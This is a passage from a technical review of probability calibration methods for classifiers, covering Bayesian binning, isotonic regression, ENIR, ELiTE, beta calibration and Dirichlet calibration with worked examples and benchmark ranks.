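and the product of the two is 0.00141. The weights are therefore 0.00159/(0.00159 + 0.00141) = 0.53 for one bin and 0.47 for two. The single bin estimates a rate of (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.5, and the lower of the two bins estimates (1 + 0.25)/(4 + 1) = 0.25. A low score maps to 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.25 = 0.38.

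The same calculation for other arrangements of the four positives gives:

| Positives among low and high scores | Weight of one bin | Weight of two bins | Low score maps to | High score maps to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The two-bin model gets nearly all the weight if the labels separate cleanly, and the one-bin model gets most of it if the scores carry no information. In the middle row, the evidence is ambiguous, so the output falls between the two models' estimates.

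Comparing the binnings by their best fit would give a different answer in that row. One bin with its best rate, 1/2, gives the labels a probability of (1/2)⁸ = 0.0039, whereas two bins with rates of 1/4 and 3/4 give them 0.0111, nearly three times as much. The finer of two nested binnings always fits at least as well as the coarser one, so best fit cannot be used to choose the number of bins. The marginal likelihood can be higher for the coarser binning, as it is here by a small margin.

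The result depends on the prior, and Sun and colleagues object that BBQ's priors are often hard to verify. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) had used a uniform prior for the rate in every bin. In the example, that prior raises the weight of two bins in the middle row from 0.47 to 0.61. In the top row, a low score would map to 0.18 instead of 0.05. The difference arises because BBQ's α_b and β_b are both below 1 whenever there are two or more bins, which makes its Beta prior highest near 0 and 1. This prior favors nearly pure bins, so four negatives in a row are enough to bring the estimated rate close to 0. With hundreds of examples per bin, the choice of prior would matter much less.

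### Averaging compared with selecting

The marginal likelihood could also be used to pick the single best binning. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues preferred averaging on general statistical grounds, and their 2014 paper compares the two approaches directly. Both methods consider every way of cutting the sorted list into bins of any size. There are 2^(n−1) such binnings, because each of the n−1 gaps between neighbouring examples may or may not hold a boundary. One method selects the binning with the highest score, and the other averages over all of them.

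Averaging gave a lower ECE than selection in seven of 11 combinations of dataset and classifier, and the same ECE in one. Selection did better in the other three, by at most 0.008, all on a heart-scan dataset with only 80 calibration examples. On census data with a naive Bayes classifier, the ECE was 0.114 with selection, 0.078 with an ordinary histogram and 0.062 with averaging, so selecting a single binning was worse than not optimising at all. Averaging beat the ordinary histogram in eight of the 11 cases.

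These results are the most direct evidence for averaging, but the method that produced them is slow. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used dynamic programming, which builds the best binning of a long list from those of shorter lists, but the time still grows with the square of n, the number of calibration examples. Without caching, each new prediction takes that long too. Restricting the average to equal-frequency binnings reduces the fitting time to order n log n, most of it for sorting. The restriction seems to make little difference to performance on datasets small enough to run both methods. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper, 2017) reports that the full average performed much like BBQ.

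### Isotonic regression, the main rival

Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it places the steps by a different rule. It assumes that a higher score never means a lower true probability. With the calibration examples sorted by score and labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, it solves

minimise Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_n

The *pool adjacent violators* algorithm finds the exact solution. It starts with pᵢ = yᵢ and, wherever a value is higher than its successor, replaces both with their average, repeating until the sequence never decreases. For example, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Each group of equal values acts as a bin, so nobody has to choose the number of bins.

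The example also shows a weakness, because the lowest group gets a probability of exactly 0 from a single negative example. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) notes that isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated probabilities, and cites a report that it overfits more readily than Platt scaling when data are scarce. BBQ at least weighs coarse binnings against fine ones and smooths the rates.

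Isotonic regression assumes that the true frequency of positives rises with the classifier's score. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper criticise this assumption, arguing that in the limit, trusting the classifier's ranking amounts to assuming that every positive scores higher than every negative. This overstates the case. If the scores are already calibrated, the true frequencies rise with them by definition, however much the classes overlap. The assumption does fail for some classifiers, including the one used in the first experiment with BBQ.

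### The original experiments

In that experiment, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues generated two classes of points that no straight line could separate. They used 1,000 points for training and calibration and another 1,000 for testing. They trained two support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a boundary. One SVM's boundary had to be a straight line, while the other's could be a quadratic curve, which suited the data almost perfectly.

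The table gives four measures. AUC is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between probability and label, so it ranks maps in the same order as the Brier score. The ECE here compares the probability of the positive class with its frequency in each of ten bins, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

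| Classifier and measure | Uncorrected | Histogram | Platt | Isotonic | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, AUC | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Linear SVM, RMSE | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Linear SVM, ECE | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Linear SVM, MCE | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic SVM, RMSE | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Quadratic SVM, ECE | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
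| Quadratic SVM, MCE | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A calibration map could raise the AUC from 0.50 to 0.85, even though no map can lower the refinement error, because the scores already contained information about the classes that their order did not reflect. Suppose one class forms a disc and the other a ring around it. If points are scored by their position along a straight line, the inner class has middling scores and the outer class has scores at both ends. A histogram can give the middle bins a high probability and the outer bins a low one. Neither Platt scaling, with its two parameters, nor isotonic regression can do this, and isotonic regression even made the ECE worse.

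This is the strongest demonstration of what a map without a fixed shape can do, but most of the improvement came from binning itself, since the ordinary histogram already reached an AUC of 0.84. Averaging lowered the ECE from 0.07 to 0.03 and the MCE from 0.19 to 0.09, but hardly changed the RMSE. The test is also unusual because the classifier being calibrated ranked no better than chance. On the well-chosen quadratic SVM, BBQ and isotonic regression performed equally well.

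The second experiment used 30 public two-class datasets and three classifiers: logistic regression, SVMs and naive Bayes. For each classifier, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues ranked the calibration methods on every dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed. On ECE and MCE, BBQ ranked significantly better than the uncorrected classifier, histogram binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression for all three classifiers. On RMSE, it ranked significantly better than all of these except isotonic regression, from which it did not differ significantly. BBQ also did better than histogram binning on AUC, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the methods.

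The averaged histogram improved on the single histogram by every measure except accuracy, on which they tied. Its lead over isotonic regression is less secure because it appears only in the two binned measures. The average ranks also do not show how large the differences were, since a method that wins narrowly on every dataset gets the same rank as one that wins by a wide margin.

### Many classes, steps and reversals

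BBQ handles only binary problems, and Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues left the extension to more classes for later work. In practice people have used the one-vs-rest reduction, as Guo and colleagues did when they applied BBQ to neural networks. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) does the same when the calibration data stay on many separate devices. Each device counts the positives and negatives of every class in a fine histogram. Merging neighbouring bins then gives coarser histograms, each with half as many bins as the last, and the histograms are averaged, weighted by BBQ's marginal likelihood. BBQ suits this setting because it needs only the counts. The class probabilities still have to be divided by their sum at the end, with the drawbacks described earlier.

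A second limit is that the average of several step functions is still a step function. If one binning has a boundary in the middle of the sorted list and another has boundaries at one third and two thirds, their average has steps at all three places and takes four values. Averaging adds steps and makes them smaller, but two nearly identical scores on either side of a boundary can still get noticeably different probabilities. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps generally outperform binning methods on the Brier score.

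The third limit comes from the same property that helped with the linear SVM. Each binning estimates the rates in its bins independently, so a lower bin can get a higher rate than the one above it. In the example with eight scores, suppose three of the low scores are positive and only one of the high ones. The two-bin model gets a weight of 0.23, and BBQ maps low scores to 0.53 and high scores to 0.47. The prior gives less weight to such reversals but does not prevent them. With one low positive and three high ones, the two-bin model had a weight of 0.47.

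Some reversals are real. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper show calibration curves for a liver-disease dataset in which, for all three of their classifiers, the lowest fifth of the scores contains more positives than the second-lowest fifth. But the dataset has only 345 examples, at most 69 in each fifth. When the shares of positives in two fifths are both near one half, the standard error of their difference is about 0.08, so a moderate reversal could easily be due to chance. If a classifier ranks well, a map that follows every reversal will often fit noise.

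### Two successors

Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper made this point against their own method. People seldom deploy a classifier with poor rankings, they argued, so a calibration method ought to make some use of the order of the scores. BBQ ignores it and isotonic regression enforces it. Their alternative, the *ensemble of near-isotonic regressions* (ENIR), which first appeared in *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015), allows reversals at a price:

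minimise ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ max(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁, 0)

The second sum adds up all the decreases between neighbours. With λ = 0 the solution reproduces the labels, and with a very large λ it is isotonic regression. Suppose two neighbouring bins of four examples have three positives and one positive respectively. Their fitted rates are (3 − λ)/4 and (1 + λ)/4, which move towards each other as λ grows, until the bins merge at λ = 1 with a rate of 0.5. Merged bins never separate again, so a single pass from small to large λ finds every solution in O(n log n) time.

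ENIR keeps the solution at each merger, leaves out the one that just copies the labels, and averages the rest. The weights come from the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises the number of bins. The map is still a step function, as in BBQ, but reversals now need enough support in the data to outweigh their penalty, and the bin boundaries follow the data instead of always dividing the list into equal parts.

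Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper compared the three methods on 40 datasets with between 42 and 581,012 examples. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, were:

| Measure | Classifier | Isotonic | BBQ | ENIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Logistic regression | 1.93 | 2.63 | 1.45 |
| RMSE | SVM | 1.85 | 2.48 | 1.68 |
| RMSE | Naive Bayes | 2.20 | 2.38 | 1.43 |
| ECE | Logistic regression | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
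| ECE | SVM | 2.08 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| ECE | Naive Bayes | 2.48 | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| MCE | Logistic regression | 2.48 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| MCE | SVM | 2.55 | 1.63 | 1.83 |
| MCE | Naive Bayes | 2.56 | 1.85 | 1.59 |

ENIR was significantly better than BBQ on RMSE for all three classifiers. On ECE the difference was significant only for naive Bayes, and on MCE it was not significant for any classifier. BBQ also did less well against isotonic regression than in the earlier comparison. It had the worst average rank on RMSE with every classifier, and its lead over isotonic regression on ECE was slight for two of the three. It kept a clear lead only on MCE. The tests compared each method only with ENIR, so they don't show whether the differences between BBQ and isotonic regression were significant.

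Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper fitted the calibration maps on the same examples that had trained the classifiers, which limits how far the ranking applies to neural networks. Reusing the training data may do little harm with simple classifiers, and Zadrozny and Elkan did so with naive Bayes, but they advised using separate data for most other learning methods. A large network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, so a histogram of those examples would show that almost every confident prediction was right.

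The step function was the target of the other successor. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper (2016), in *Binary Classifier Calibration Using an Ensemble of Linear Trend Estimation*, replaced the steps with straight segments joined end to end. Their method, ELiTE, solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |vᵢ|

where vᵢ is the change in the slope of the map from one example to the next. Penalising the absolute values makes most of the changes exactly zero, so the slope changes at only a few points, and the data determine where. The map has no jumps, and neighbouring segments share an endpoint, so their estimates are no longer independent. ELiTE fits 50 values of λ and averages the results, again with weights that balance fit against complexity.

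The weights matter here as they do in BBQ. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper tried the ordinary Akaike information criterion, a common score with a lighter penalty on complexity, and found that it overfitted severely, while a version corrected for small samples did not. Using curved segments instead of straight ones also led to overfitting.

On 35 datasets, ELiTE was significantly better than BBQ on RMSE and AUC with all three classifiers. Its advantage on ECE was significant only with logistic regression. This fits the idea that steps lose information about the order of examples, which affects AUC and RMSE but has little effect on ECE. ELiTE's lead over isotonic regression on RMSE was significant only with the SVM.

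On the 40 datasets, median differences between ENIR and ELiTE were below 0.01 on every measure and mostly favoured ELiTE, which took at least eight times as long to run. Each keeps one of BBQ's limits, since ENIR still produces steps and ELiTE does not penalise reversals. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper suggested adding ENIR's penalty to ELiTE's objective, which would address both limits, but left this for future work. Both methods also still handle only yes/no problems. Their inventors expected them to extend to many classes as isotonic regression had, by recalibrating each class separately.

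## Dirichlet calibration and the case for a class-by-class map

Kull and colleagues examined a wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling lowered its confidence-ECE from 0.0451 to 0.0078, but its predicted probabilities for two classes were still miscalibrated.

To check whether the remaining ECE of 0.0078 could be due to chance, they drew artificial labels from the corrected probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the artificial labels should give about the same ECE as the real ones. Of 10,000 sets of artificial labels, 170 gave a higher ECE, a p-value of 0.017. The network therefore passes as confidence-calibrated at their chosen significance level of 0.01, though it would fail at the more usual 0.05.

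The same test applied to classwise-ECE gave a p-value below 0.0001. Class 2 occurred more often than predicted in every bin, and class 4 showed the opposite error. Dirichlet calibration reduced the binned error for class 2 from 0.0098 to 0.0033, and the total over the ten classes from 0.048 to 0.029. The p-value rose to 0.016, so the result again passes at 0.01 but not at 0.05. The errors are small, about one percentage point for class 2 before Dirichlet calibration.

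### Deriving the map

Kull and colleagues wanted a family of calibration maps that could express the biases of single classes and of pairs of classes. They also wanted it to include the identity map, so that a classifier that was already calibrated could be left unchanged. Each map in the family should be exactly right for some possible classifier, and the parameters should be interpretable.

The derivation starts with how the output vectors are spread within each class. Photographs of cats mostly get a high probability for cat, but some get a vector divided between cat and dog. Kull and colleagues modelled this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from a single probability to a vector of k probabilities. For class i, its density at the vector q is

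fᵢ(q) = (1/B(αᵢ)) × Πⱼ qⱼ^(αᵢⱼ − 1)

where αᵢ₁, …, αᵢₖ are positive parameters and B(αᵢ) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If αᵢⱼ is large compared with the other parameters for class i, examples of that class tend to get a high probability for class j.

If πᵢ is the overall frequency of class i, Bayes' theorem gives the ideal calibration map for such a classifier:

P(Y = i | p(X) = q) = πᵢ fᵢ(q) / Σₗ πₗ fₗ(q)

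The logarithm of the numerator is

log πᵢ − log B(αᵢ) + Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) log qⱼ

which is linear in the log-probabilities. With wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ − 1 and bᵢ = log πᵢ − log B(αᵢ), the map becomes

g(q) = softmax(W log q + b)

where W is a k-by-k matrix, b is a vector of k offsets, and log q contains the logarithm of each entry of q.

One fits W and b directly, without estimating the αᵢⱼ, by minimising the log loss on the calibration set, usually with a penalty on large parameters. This is ordinary logistic regression for k classes with the k log-probabilities as inputs, so the problem is convex and standard software can solve it. In a neural network, the map is a logarithm, one linear layer and a softmax added after the existing output.

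The formula is exact whenever the log-ratio of any two class densities is linear in the log-probabilities, so the output vectors do not have to follow Dirichlet distributions. Bayes' theorem depends only on the ratios between the class densities, so any factor that all the densities share cancels. Logits that are normally distributed within each class, with the same covariance matrix for every class, also meet the condition. Berta and colleagues stress that a wide range of distributions lead to logistic maps, so fitting one does not mean assuming any particular distribution. If the log-ratios are not linear, the fitted map can at best be a good approximation.

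### What the off-diagonal entries do

The map can also be written as a product:

gᵢ(q) ∝ exp(bᵢ) × Πⱼ qⱼ^wᵢⱼ

Each corrected probability is a product of powers of all the original probabilities, normalized so that the results sum to one. The diagonal entry wᵢᵢ determines how strongly the corrected probability of class i depends on that class's original probability, and the off-diagonal entry wᵢⱼ makes it also depend on the original probability of class j.

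Suppose there are three classes, b is zero and W is the identity matrix except that w₂₁ = 0.5. The map then multiplies the probability of class 2 by √q₁ before the final division. Three predictions change as follows:

| Classifier's output | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.72, 0.17, 0.10) |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.19, 0.42, 0.38) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.17, 0.32, 0.51) |

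The correction hardly changes the first prediction, because √0.7 is 0.84. In the second, √0.1 is 0.32, so class 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.42. In the first and third rows, class 2 starts with twice the probability of class 3. After the correction, the ratio is 1.67 in the first row but only 0.63 in the third, so the predicted class in the third row changes from 2 to 3.

Such a map could make sense if classes 1, 2 and 3 are cat, lynx and dog. The classifier usually gives real lynxes some score for cat, so a high lynx score with almost no cat score is suspicious. Temperature scaling cannot use this pattern, because it changes the ratio between lynx and dog in the same way whatever the cat score. A one-vs-rest method cannot learn it either, since it fits the lynx map on the lynx score alone.

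The off-diagonal entries can also make the probabilities worse, because the factor qⱼ^wᵢⱼ can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of cat is 10⁻⁸, which is not unusual for a confident network, √q₁ is 10⁻⁴ and lynx loses nearly all its probability. At this q₁, an error of only 0.05 in w₂₁ changes the ratio between lynx and dog by a factor of 2.5. With many classes, most of the probabilities in a vector are tiny, so a fit needs to get many such entries right.

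### Simpler maps within the family

Restricting W and b gives several simpler maps:

| W | b | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix I | 0 | No change |
| I/T | 0 | Temperature scaling |
| Diagonal | Free | Vector scaling on log-probabilities |
| Full | Free | Dirichlet calibration |

Without a penalty, an exact fit of the full matrix therefore has a log loss no higher than temperature scaling's on the calibration set, though not necessarily on new data.

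Matrix scaling, as Guo and colleagues defined it, looks almost the same but applies the matrix to the raw logits z. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, so Dirichlet calibration has to treat them alike. Matrix scaling can treat them differently. If s = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), then log qⱼ = zⱼ − s, and the score for class i becomes

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log qⱼ + bᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ + bᵢ − s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

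If all rows of W have the same sum, the last term is the same for every class and the softmax cancels it, so the two methods agree. Temperature scaling is an example, since each row sums to 1/T. If the row sums differ, matrix scaling can use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. This seems to help little. Kull and colleagues measured an average gain of less than 1 per cent on neural networks, and in Berta and colleagues' benchmark *CalArena*, fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on logits.

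The matrix and offsets have k(k + 1) entries, but not all of them matter. Adding the same number to every entry in a column of W raises the scores of all classes equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. One entry in each of the k columns is therefore redundant, and so is one offset, which leaves

k(k + 1) − k − 1 = k² − 1

effective parameters. That is 8 instead of 12 for three classes, 99 instead of 110 for ten, and 9,999 instead of 10,100 for a hundred. The redundancy matters for interpreting the matrix, but hardly reduces the risk of overfitting.

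### Beta calibration, the two-class case

With two classes, k² − 1 is 3. If s is the predicted probability of the positive class, the map is

g(s) = σ(u log s − v log(1 − s) + h)

with u = w₁₁ − w₂₁, v = w₂₂ − w₁₂ and h = b₁ − b₂. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, had introduced this map two years before the version for many classes. They derived it in the same way, from Beta-distributed scores within each of the two classes.

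They objected to applying Platt scaling to probabilities instead of log-odds. The usual derivation assumes normally distributed scores, but a normal distribution extends beyond 0 and 1. The resulting curve is also always S-shaped, so it cannot reproduce the identity map and can make an already calibrated classifier worse. This shape suits scores that are too close to the middle. Naive Bayes and some versions of AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, produce scores that are too extreme and need a curve that pulls them back.

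The beta map can correct a naive Bayes classifier exactly. Suppose the classifier receives three copies of the same calibrated feature and treats them as independent evidence. A true probability of 0.7 then becomes 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93. The beta map with u = v = 1/3 and h = 0 recovers the true probability from every such score. Temperature scaling with T = 3 is the same map, so this example does not require the beta map's extra parameters.

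As *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes, setting u = v gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and also setting h = 0 gives temperature scaling. Unequal u and v allow different corrections for low and high scores. When s is small, log(1 − s) is near zero and the corrected log-odds are roughly h + u log(s/(1 − s)). When s is close to 1, v replaces u. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the resulting map as approximately two straight lines on a plot with log-odds on both axes, whereas temperature scaling gives a single line. The two lines always meet at s = 0.5. In one example where the true map bent elsewhere, beta calibration missed the bend, but a piecewise-linear map with free breakpoints followed it well.

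The 2017 experiments used 41 datasets, with naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost as classifiers. For datasets with more than two classes, the task was to separate the largest class from the rest. On naive Bayes and the original AdaBoost, beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling on both log loss and Brier score. For the original AdaBoost, the average ranks on log loss were 1.27 for beta calibration, 2.41 for Platt scaling, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for no correction. The second version of AdaBoost pulls its scores towards 0.5, which suits Platt scaling's S-shaped curve, and there beta calibration and Platt scaling did not differ significantly. On the Brier score, beta calibration was not significantly better than isotonic regression with any classifier.

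### Reading a fitted map

Because of the redundant parameters, two matrices with different entries can describe the same map. Kull and colleagues therefore defined a canonical form, in which each map has exactly one description:

g(q) = softmax(A log(kq) + log c)

The matrix A is W with the smallest entry in each column subtracted from that whole column, so the smallest entry in every column of A is zero. The vector c is the map's output for the uniform prediction (1/k, …, 1/k). In the lynx example, A is the same as W, and c is (0.39, 0.22, 0.39). Although all the offsets in b are zero, the map gives lynx a lower probability than the other two classes even when the classifier has no preference.

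An entry aᵢⱼ contributes the factor (kqⱼ)^aᵢⱼ to the score of class i. The factor is above 1 if qⱼ is greater than the even share 1/k, and below 1 if qⱼ is smaller. A large aᵢⱼ therefore moves probability towards class i when qⱼ is high and away from it when qⱼ is low.

For a simple neural network trained on a dataset of 4,177 abalones in three classes, the fitted canonical form was:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | c |
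|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Class 2 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Class 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The second and third diagonal entries are close to 1, and c is nearly uniform. The exceptions are the 0.54 and the 0.50 in the first row, which make class 1 depend less on its own score and more on the score of class 3. The prediction (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) becomes about (0.29, 0.16, 0.55). Classes 1 and 2 had equal scores, but the map gives class 1 nearly twice the probability of class 2, evidently because class 1 is the more likely alternative when class 3 gets a high score.

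Kull and colleagues also show the map for a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. The largest off-diagonal entry, 0.63, is in the row for class 2 and the column for class 8. It raises the probability of class 2 when class 8 scores highly, and after recalibration the network misclassified 26 fewer examples of class 2 as class 8. Overall, it classified 101 more test images correctly, with 50 more correct predictions for class 2 but 18 fewer for class 0.

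Individual entries are hard to interpret because every corrected probability depends on a whole row of A and on the final division. Kull and colleagues suggest reading a column at the point where its class has almost no probability and the other classes share the rest equally. The lynx map changes (0.01, 0.495, 0.495) to about (0.02, 0.09, 0.89), so it gives dog most of the probability when cat is nearly ruled out. A conference reviewer of their paper still found the interpretations difficult and "not clearly beneficial". The matrix can be informative for three classes, but with a hundred classes there are 10,000 entries to inspect.

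### Tests on 231 combinations of data and classifier

Kull and colleagues tested Dirichlet calibration on 21 public datasets with 11 kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes, decision trees, random forests, SVMs and a simple neural network. The smallest dataset had 150 irises, the largest had 101,500 records from a space shuttle, and none had more than 15 classes.

Kull and colleagues used nested cross-validation. In the outer loop, they divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They did this for five different divisions, which gave 25 tests per combination. Within each training portion, they used Platt's three-part scheme and averaged the three corrected predictions. To limit overfitting, they added an L2 penalty (a constant times the sum of the squared parameters) to the log loss. The constant chosen was most often 0.001 or smaller.

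The outcome measures included the log loss and the number of classwise tests, out of 25, that found no significant miscalibration at the 0.05 level. These tests used artificial labels, as in the CIFAR-10 example. Passing is weak evidence of good calibration on the smallest datasets, since a fifth of the iris dataset is only 30 flowers.

An earlier version of the paper by Kull and colleagues ranked seven options, including no correction. The final version by Kull and colleagues added vector scaling, whose absence a reviewer had criticised, and Dirichlet calibration with ODIR, a penalty designed mainly for neural networks. The average ranks were as follows, with lower ranks being better:

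| Method | Log loss, earlier | Log loss, final | Classwise test, earlier | Classwise test, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, L2 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 2.34 | 3.07 |
| Dirichlet, ODIR | – | 3.48 | – | 3.97 |
| Beta, one-vs-rest | 2.92 | 4.21 | 3.15 | 4.12 |
| Vector scaling | – | 4.38 | – | 4.21 |
| Equal-width bins | 3.54 | 5.10 | 4.11 | 5.98 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.48 | 5.93 | 3.27 | 4.01 |
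| Temperature scaling | 4.61 | 5.66 | 4.37 | 5.40 |
| Equal-frequency bins | 4.66 | 6.28 | 5.73 | 7.75 |
| No correction | 5.54 | 7.24 | 5.02 | 6.50 |

Dirichlet calibration with the L2 penalty ranked first on both measures in both versions, and its lead was statistically significant on each measure in the earlier version. It also ranked well ahead of vector scaling, which suggests that the off-diagonal entries helped beyond the benefit of treating each class separately. Neither version included BBQ, so among binning methods the experiments compare Dirichlet calibration only with single histograms.

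In the earlier version, temperature scaling probably did worse than it should have, most likely because the search for the temperature failed. On a six-class dataset of satellite images, it left the log loss of naive Bayes unchanged at 3.87. A very high temperature would have reduced the log loss to log 6, or 1.79, by giving each class a probability of 1/6. On eight of the 20 datasets listed for naive Bayes, temperature scaling ended up with a higher log loss than equal probabilities would have given. The final version may have corrected this, at least in part. With random forests, temperature scaling had tied with no correction on log loss in the earlier version, but in the final one it ranked 3.9 and no correction ranked 7.0. Dirichlet calibration with the L2 penalty ranked behind it at 5.7.

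The average ranks on log loss in the final version show how much depends on the classifier:

| Classifier | Dirichlet, L2 | Beta | Vector | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Logistic regression | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Simple neural network | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
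| Decision tree | 3.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Dirichlet calibration did best on naive Bayes, where the gains were sometimes large. On a dataset of 1,728 cars in four classes, it lowered the log loss from 1.56 to 0.38, while one-vs-rest beta calibration reached 0.59. But on the abalone data, Dirichlet, beta and temperature scaling all gave a log loss of 0.89.

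Isotonic regression did better on decision trees and, by a small margin, on nearest neighbours. Its lead on nearest neighbours was clear in the earlier version, at 1.6 against 3.8. A likely reason is that these classifiers often output probabilities of exactly zero, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does whenever none of the neighbours belongs to a class. Since zero has no logarithm, Kull and colleagues replaced it with the smallest usable positive number, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, whose logarithm is −708. An exponent of 0.0055 would bring that number up to about 0.02, but it would also turn both 0.2 and 0.8 into values above 0.99. No single power can correct the zeros and keep the other scores apart, whereas isotonic regression can give the zeros a step of their own.

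Isotonic regression did badly on log loss for most other classifiers, partly because it can itself output zeros. Silva Filho and colleagues note that practitioners commonly replace these zeros with a small positive number. On measures that penalize zeros less, isotonic regression and Dirichlet calibration were close. In the earlier version, isotonic regression ranked slightly ahead on classwise-ECE (2.67 against 2.76) and confidence-ECE (2.42 against 2.80), while Dirichlet calibration ranked ahead on the Brier score (2.48 against 2.67). None of these differences was significant.

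Average ranks can also hide occasional large failures. In the 1,365 tabular experiments of *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues used Dirichlet calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001, because tuning the penalty for each dataset would have taken too long. Dirichlet calibration lowered the log loss by 0.009 on average, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015. But when they ranked the methods on each of the 65 datasets, Dirichlet calibration was significantly better than no correction, and temperature scaling was not. Both results make sense if the full matrix helps on most datasets but overfits badly on a few.

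## Whether regularisation keeps the full matrix from overfitting

Guo and colleagues claimed that a map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit even with regularisation. Kull and colleagues agreed that "some overfitting happens", but argued that a suitable penalty keeps it small enough for the full matrix to beat temperature scaling on many networks, including some with 100 classes.

With a penalty, a parameter becomes large only if that lowers the log loss by more than it raises the penalty. The L2 penalty, which Kull and colleagues used on tabular data, applies equally to every parameter. This is a drawback for a full matrix, because the map that leaves predictions unchanged has ones on the diagonal, and L2 penalises those too. A very strong L2 penalty shrinks the whole matrix to zero, which gives every input the same uniform prediction. A weak one lets the diagonal stay near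 one but barely restrains the off-diagonal entries, of which there are 9,900 with 100 classes.

### The ODIR penalty

For neural networks, Kull and colleagues proposed off-diagonal and intercept regularisation (ODIR), which minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(g(p(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ × (1/(k(k − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢⱼ² + μ × (1/k) Σⱼ bⱼ²

The first term is the average log loss on the calibration set. The second is the mean square of the off-diagonal entries, multiplied by a strength λ. The third is the mean square of the offsets, multiplied by a separate strength μ. The offsets need their own strength because they work on a different scale from the matrix entries, which multiply log-probabilities, while offsets are added to class scores. Neither penalty includes the diagonal entries, so giving each class its own multiplier adds no penalty.

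Setting both penalty strengths, λ and μ, to zero gives the unpenalised full matrix. A very large λ with μ at zero gives vector scaling on the log-probabilities. If both are very large, only one multiplier per class remains.

Because the second term is a mean, the penalty on a single entry falls as the number of classes rises. With λ = 1, an off-diagonal entry of 0.5 adds 0.25/90, or 0.0028, to the objective for ten classes, but only 0.25/9,900, or 0.000025, for 100. λ has to be 110 times as large for 100 classes as for ten to penalise a single entry equally.

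Kull and colleagues therefore chose λ and μ separately for each network by five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate pair of values, they fitted the map five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the calibration set to check it on. They then kept the five maps fitted with the best pair and averaged their predictions. With 5,000 calibration images, each fit uses 4,000.

### Fourteen networks

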